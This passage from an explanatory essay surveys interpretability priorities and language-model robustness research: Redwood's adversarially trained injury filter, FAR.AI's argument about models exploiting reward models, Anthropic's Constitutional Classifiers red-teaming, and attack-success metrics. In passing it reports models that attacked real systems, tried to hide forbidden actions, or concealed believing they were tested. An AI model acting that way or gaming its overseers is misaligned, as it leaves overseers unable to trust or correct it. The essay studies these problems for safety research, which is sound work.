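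Other researchers doubt that readable neurons change much. Newsroom America reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Nanda found it interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' internal computation. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be right, since someone can know what most words in a language mean and still be unable to follow an argument written in it. Cammarata accepted that some readers had taken the claims too far, and that it remains an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

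### Full reverse engineering

The circuits team had hoped that claims about small circuits would eventually add up to an understanding of whole networks. Two of the largest interpretability teams have now moved away from that goal. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The Anthropic team had mainly tried to break models down into interpretable components and explain how these produce behavior, but it now prioritizes work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

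Lindsey writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult. This is significant evidence because it comes from the group that inherited the circuits program and had more people and computing power than the original team. But difficulty was only one reason for the change of direction. Anthropic also needed to investigate cases in which its models had attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Newer models also solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people learn less from reading their output. A team could change direction for those reasons even if it still thought full reverse engineering was possible.

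One of the newer tools describes activations in words instead of splitting them into components. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The description replaces a sparse autoencoder's list of features, and the reconstruction error replaces the error term in its loss. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used the descriptions to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this. They checked these findings with other methods, which was necessary because the training rewards descriptions that let the second copy recover the activation and does not explicitly reward true ones.

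Lindsey reports that Anthropic now bases some of its monitoring on tools that translate activations into text, though the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defense. This is close to the fallback Olah described in 2021, which was to catch some problems without promising to catch them all. Cammarata and colleagues at Goodfire are still pursuing the original program of studying neurons and their circuits directly, and now use agents to run the experiments.

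## What language-model robustness took from vision

Researchers who wanted language models to withstand attack kept many of the methods they had developed on images. They still trained models on the failures an adversary had found, tested defenses against attackers who knew how the defenses worked, and distrusted average scores. They largely stopped limiting the size of the change an attacker could make to an input, and they dropped most robustness certificates, because both rely on properties of images that text does not share.

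### Small changes and correct answers

In the min–max problem of Mądry and colleagues, an attacker may change each pixel slightly, and the photograph's original label remains correct. Text has no agreed measure of a slight change. Changing "safe" to "unsafe" in a sentence about a medicine adds two letters and reverses the meaning, while a paraphrase can replace nearly every word and preserve it. Measuring the distance between embeddings does not solve the problem, because words with opposite meanings appear in similar contexts and so often have similar embeddings.

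The correct output is also harder to define for a language model. A photograph of a cat has one right label, but a request for advice has many good answers. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explained why image researchers needed a norm limit on changes to the image. If an attacker replaces the cat with a dog, the label should change, so an attack counts only if the picture still shows a cat. Attacks on a chatbot's safety rules need no such limit. Its developers want it never to give instructions for building a bomb, whatever the user writes, so the attacker has no original input to stay close to.

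The min–max problem then becomes

min_θ max_{x ∈ A} H(x, f_θ(x))

Here *f_θ*(x) is the model's answer to the text *x*, *A* is the set of texts an attacker may submit, and *H* is the harm in the answer. For an image classifier, a norm limit defines *A*, and a loss based on the correct label replaces *H*. For a language model, *A* contains almost every possible text, and someone has to judge *H*. Adversarial training can still use any failures people find, but a certificate has to cover all of *A* and needs an exact formula for *H*. Rando, Carlini and colleagues saw little hope of principled defenses under these conditions.

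Finding the worst input is also harder for language models than for image classifiers. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini says that gradient descent is basically the only way to make adversarial images. Automated searches can also find text that defeats a language model's safety training, but Rando and colleagues reported that human experts found stronger attacks. A defender therefore cannot measure robustness by running a standard program overnight, the way image researchers did with PGD.

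### "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety"

Some image researchers wanted to move beyond norm limits before language models made this necessary. In the 2021 agenda *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that simplified problems help research progress, but advised against concentrating on any one of them. Much like Gilmer and colleagues, they recommended studying attacks that people can see and attacks whose form the defender does not know in advance.

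The agenda treated attacks and rare accidents as parts of one robustness problem. Its examples include stop signs that a driver should ignore, such as one on a shirt or one held upside down by a traffic officer. Hendrycks and his coauthors thought that a system built to withstand an adversary's worst inputs might also handle unusual events better. The tests by Kang and colleagues give this idea only limited support, because training networks against pixel changes only partly protected them from other attacks.

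The agenda also covered problems beyond classification. It suggested studying "competent errors", such as when a digital assistant can book a flight with a credit card but chooses the wrong destination. This example resembles what Christiano had called a malign failure, but with much lower stakes. The agenda also proposed detectors of malicious use that could trigger a fail-safe, and noted that a system may be practical to defend if outsiders can query it but cannot see its weights. Companies now protect their hosted language models in roughly this way.

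### Redwood Research's injury filter

Christiano, whose case for worst-case guarantees had drawn on image research, also proposed an early test of adversarial training on language models. The nonprofit Redwood Research ran the test and reported it in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022). The system had to add a sentence to three sentences of fan fiction without introducing an injury to any character, with an injury standing in for a catastrophe.

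One language model, the generator, proposed sentences. A second, smaller model, the classifier, estimated the probability that a sentence introduced an injury. The system rejected any sentence that scored above a threshold and drew new ones until one passed. The adversaries had no norm limit and could write any story and any continuation.

In Filan's AXRP interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler said the team chose a task that only people could judge because researchers will eventually have to deal with goals that nobody can specify formally. He added that researchers with an automatic check might be tempted to use it far more often than anyone could consult a human overseer.

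The team trained its first classifier on 166,210 labeled snippets, about 10% of which contained injuries. Contractors then attacked it through a web page that showed the classifier's score for whatever they wrote. They could submit a snippet if it scored below 5% and they believed it contained an injury. This round added 1,492 snippets to the training data, and GPT-3 paraphrases of such attacks added another 12,514.

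In the last round, the contractors had tools that used gradients, as a saliency map does, to highlight the words with the most influence on the classifier's score. The tools also suggested replacements that would lower the score. The contractors used them to produce 4,904 more training snippets. This made the contractors close to white-box attackers, since the tools gave them information from inside the classifier.

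Because a filter could avoid injuries by rejecting every sentence, the team also measured quality. Raters compared filtered sentences with unfiltered ones, and the team chose the strictest threshold that did not noticeably lower quality. The final classifier rejected any sentence it considered more than 0.18% likely to contain an injury. The filters rejected 50–60% of the generator's proposals, yet raters preferred the final filter's sentences 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

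On 100,033 new snippets, 2,447 of which contained injuries, the final classifier missed two. It also rejected 24.5% of the harmless snippets. Among the snippets it accepted, the injury rate was therefore

2 / (2 + 0.755 × 97,586) ≈ 0.003%,

compared with 2.4% before filtering. But the first classifier had also missed only two. The strict threshold produced the improvement, and adversarial training added nothing measurable on ordinary stories.

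Adversarial training made failures harder to find when people searched for them. The table shows the average time a contractor needed to find one, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Contractor's equipment | First classifier | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| Rewriting tools | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

The team estimated that finding one failure of the first classifier by random sampling would require labeling about 30,000 snippets, costing about $10,000. A contractor with the tools could find one for about $8. Even a very low average failure rate is therefore a poor guide to how a system will perform against someone looking for failures.

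The final classifier resisted most of the examples that had fooled earlier versions, while examples that fooled it usually fooled the earlier versions too. This suggests that training removed old failures without creating many new ones. The remaining failures also seemed milder to one researcher, who compared ten snippets per classifier. The worst from the first classifier involved a character who had lost a hand, while the worst from the final classifier only implied that someone's father had died.

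### The team's reassessment

Ziegler told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing", and the team later said that its first announcement had been too positive. The team had hoped for a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced text describing an injury. After the paper came out, a team member used the tools for about 40 minutes and found an explicit description of a violent death that the classifier rated as having a 0.10% chance of describing an injury.

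Doubling the attack time is a small gain compared with that goal. Reaching about 1,800 hours, or roughly a working year, from 26 minutes would take 12 more doublings, and the later ones might be much harder to achieve than the first.

The team blamed its own choices more than adversarial training. It had told contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping some injury in the text, so they mostly wrote borderline cases and the classifier never trained on the worst ones. The team updated the classifier only once during the last round, so contractors could reuse the same tricks. The classifier was also too small to learn much from the attacks. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, it judged more than 99% of held-out tool-assisted snippets harmless, although most contained injuries.

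The team suspected that much of the apparent gain came from the model recognizing the contractors' style. Image classifiers trained on examples generated with the fast gradient sign method had shown a similar weakness.

The choice of task was a more basic problem. The classifier usually failed because it did not understand a story, which Christiano would call a benign failure. A larger model might make fewer such mistakes without anyone learning how to align it. The team next wanted tasks where only a competent model could cause a catastrophe. The experiment is good evidence that adversarial training does not easily produce near-perfect reliability, but weak evidence about whether a better-run project could achieve it. It also hardly tested malign failures.

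### Models that oversee other models

In March 2023, the safety nonprofit FAR.AI drew a wider lesson from failures like these. Many plans for aligning advanced AI use one model to help train or check another. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, a reward model learns from people's ratings how to score answers, and the main model then trains to earn higher scores. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argues that such training rewards the main model for finding the reward model's mistakes. The main model thus takes the attacker's role in the min–max problem, even if it doesn't intend to cheat.

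An invented example shows how fast a small error rate can grow. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is worthless but gets the highest possible score from the reward model. If a program draws *N* answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the probability that it keeps a worthless one is

1 − 0.999ᴺ

If a reward model misjudges 0.1% of answers, a search over 1,000 independently sampled answers has a 63% chance of including at least one that it misjudges.

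FAR.AI rated the risk as high for methods that train a model directly against another model's judgment, and lower for training a model to imitate people and for tools that only check a finished model. Even a checking tool comes under optimization pressure if developers keep adjusting and retraining a model until it passes. The ratings were subjective, as were FAR.AI's estimates of when researchers would solve adversarial robustness: 20% before AI transforms society, 45% afterward, and 35% never.

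FAR.AI's best evidence that capability alone does not bring robustness came from Go. Its researchers and their collaborators trained a program to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program. The attacking program won 97% of its games against one version of KataGo, with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. A later attack won 76% of games even when KataGo searched 10 million positions. Go should favor robustness, because the aim of the game is to beat an opponent. FAR.AI acknowledged that most other research on the problem concerned images and small changes to inputs, and that an AI system might need to avoid only catastrophic mistakes, which could be easier.

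FAR.AI therefore preferred methods that would work even if the helper models were vulnerable. Developers could keep the tools that check the main model out of its training, and use several different kinds. They could also periodically return the main model to an earlier version and retrain it with the improved reward model, so that it would not be rewarded again for the same exploit.

One commenter on FAR.AI's case against human feedback thought ordinary human feedback already tolerated weak reward models fairly well. The commenter argued that if people keep rating the main model's new answers, they will see its tricks and correct the reward model, which only has to be accurate about what the main model currently does. An author replied that each trick might need its own correction, which could require an impractical number of ratings. The author also worried that rewarding one trick could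 strengthen a part of the model that later learned to hide. They did not settle how often this would happen, though FAR.AI's case depends heavily on it.

The commenter also pointed out that vulnerability can be useful, because people might trick a dishonest AI system into revealing that it has already broken into a server. The author agreed that vulnerability could be desirable in the model under test, but not in the models that oversee it. The author expected such tests to work only briefly, perhaps as an early warning, because a capable system might soon repair its own weaknesses. The commenter still guessed that solving adversarial robustness would do more good than harm.

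### Filters on a commercial model

Anthropic protects its language models with a system much like Redwood's, in which classifiers check what another model writes. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) described the first generation. The classifiers learn from synthetic examples based on a "constitution", a set of written rules about harmful and harmless content. They were less robust without the rules about harmless content. This generation refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic and used 23% more compute.

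Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tried to make the filters stronger and reduce the compute they need. The older version had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. The new one has a classifier that evaluates the answer together with the prompt, because an answer can look harmless without the question.

To compare versions, the researchers had people look for a single attack that would extract detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack worked on a question if it produced an answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's, and it counted as a high-risk failure if it worked on more than five of the eight.

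| Version | Queries | High-risk failures | Failures per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |

Failures appear to have fallen by half in the first two rows, but the numbers are small. If every query had the same chance of success against either version, a result at least this favorable to the new version would occur about one time in four. The time attackers needed also suggests an improvement. Four attacks on the old version got answers to all eight questions, taking 27 hours each on average, while the only such attack on the new version took 100 hours.

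Reading whole exchanges made the filter about 50% more expensive, which is why the researchers divided the work into two stages. A cheap classifier reads everything and passes on about 10% of exchanges to one that costs three times as much. If the cheap classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the total is

1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units,

instead of 3 units for using the expensive classifier on everything. The first stage can afford many false alarms, because they only lead to a second look.

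The final version replaced the first stage with a linear probe, which reads the protected model's own activations *h* and computes

P(harmful) = σ(w · h + b),

where σ turns any number into a probability. The probe looks for one direction in the activations that distinguishes harmful exchanges from harmless ones. It learns this direction from labeled examples, and it costs almost nothing to run because the model has already computed *h*.

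With a probe in the second stage as well, the filter used less than a fortieth as much compute as the version that ran one large classifier on every exchange. It flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic, compared with 0.38% for the first generation. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a method that got the model to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

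That is a strong result for a defense, but not a certificate of robustness. Participants had also failed to find such a method against the two-stage version without probes, but experts outside the program later found several, using automated tools and substantial effort. The final version could have similar weaknesses that participants did not find in 1,700 hours.

### Counting successful attacks

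Researchers can count an image classifier's errors by comparing its answers with the labels. For language models, they usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced a harmful answer. That rate depends on who or what decides whether an answer is harmful. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on such tests. Five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the decision to an automated evaluator.

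Wan and colleagues then ran eight common evaluators on the same 1,040 answers from two language models. A human judge found 4.2% of the first model's answers and 5.0% of the second's harmful, which is not a significant difference. One evaluator classified 4.4% and 1.9% as harmful, making the second model look safer, but it had missed many fake news stories and fake reviews. Another classified 3.5% and 7.7% as harmful, making the first model look safer, but it had flagged refusals that merely mentioned bombs.

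The success rate also depended on the cutoff. When an evaluator scored answers from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or more gave a rate of 4.6%, and counting only scores of 5 gave 1.3%. One of the researchers did the human labeling alone, so those labels are debatable, but the disagreement among the evaluators does not depend on them.

Wan and colleagues recommended that researchers state what they count as harm, check their evaluator against a small labeled sample, and publish the evaluator's instructions, version and cutoff. Researchers who compare models should consider using more than one evaluator. Rando and colleagues had warned that a defense that filters answers with a model similar to the evaluator may get a nearly perfect score because the two make the same mistakes.

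After a decade of research, the problem of small pixel changes was still unsolved, even though everyone agreed on what counted as success. Rando and colleagues feared that a second decade of work on vaguer problems would produce no meaningful progress. They asked researchers to say whether a paper studies a real security risk or tries to advance scientific understanding, much as Olsson had asked of work on adversarial images in 2019. For scientific work, they recommended narrow, precisely defined problems.

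Rando and colleagues also considered reasons for optimism. The field may look worse off only because it has moved from toy problems to real ones. Forbidding a few kinds of answer might be easier than labeling every image correctly, and newer models seem harder to attack. But they argued that newer models had improved mostly in their average behavior, and that most models still produced harmful answers under a determined attack.

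The results of Cunningham and colleagues are better evidence of progress than average scores because they come from people who spent many hours trying to break the filters. However, they are harder to check than results for the image defenses of 2018, because researchers outside Anthropic can query a protected model but cannot examine the filters' weights.
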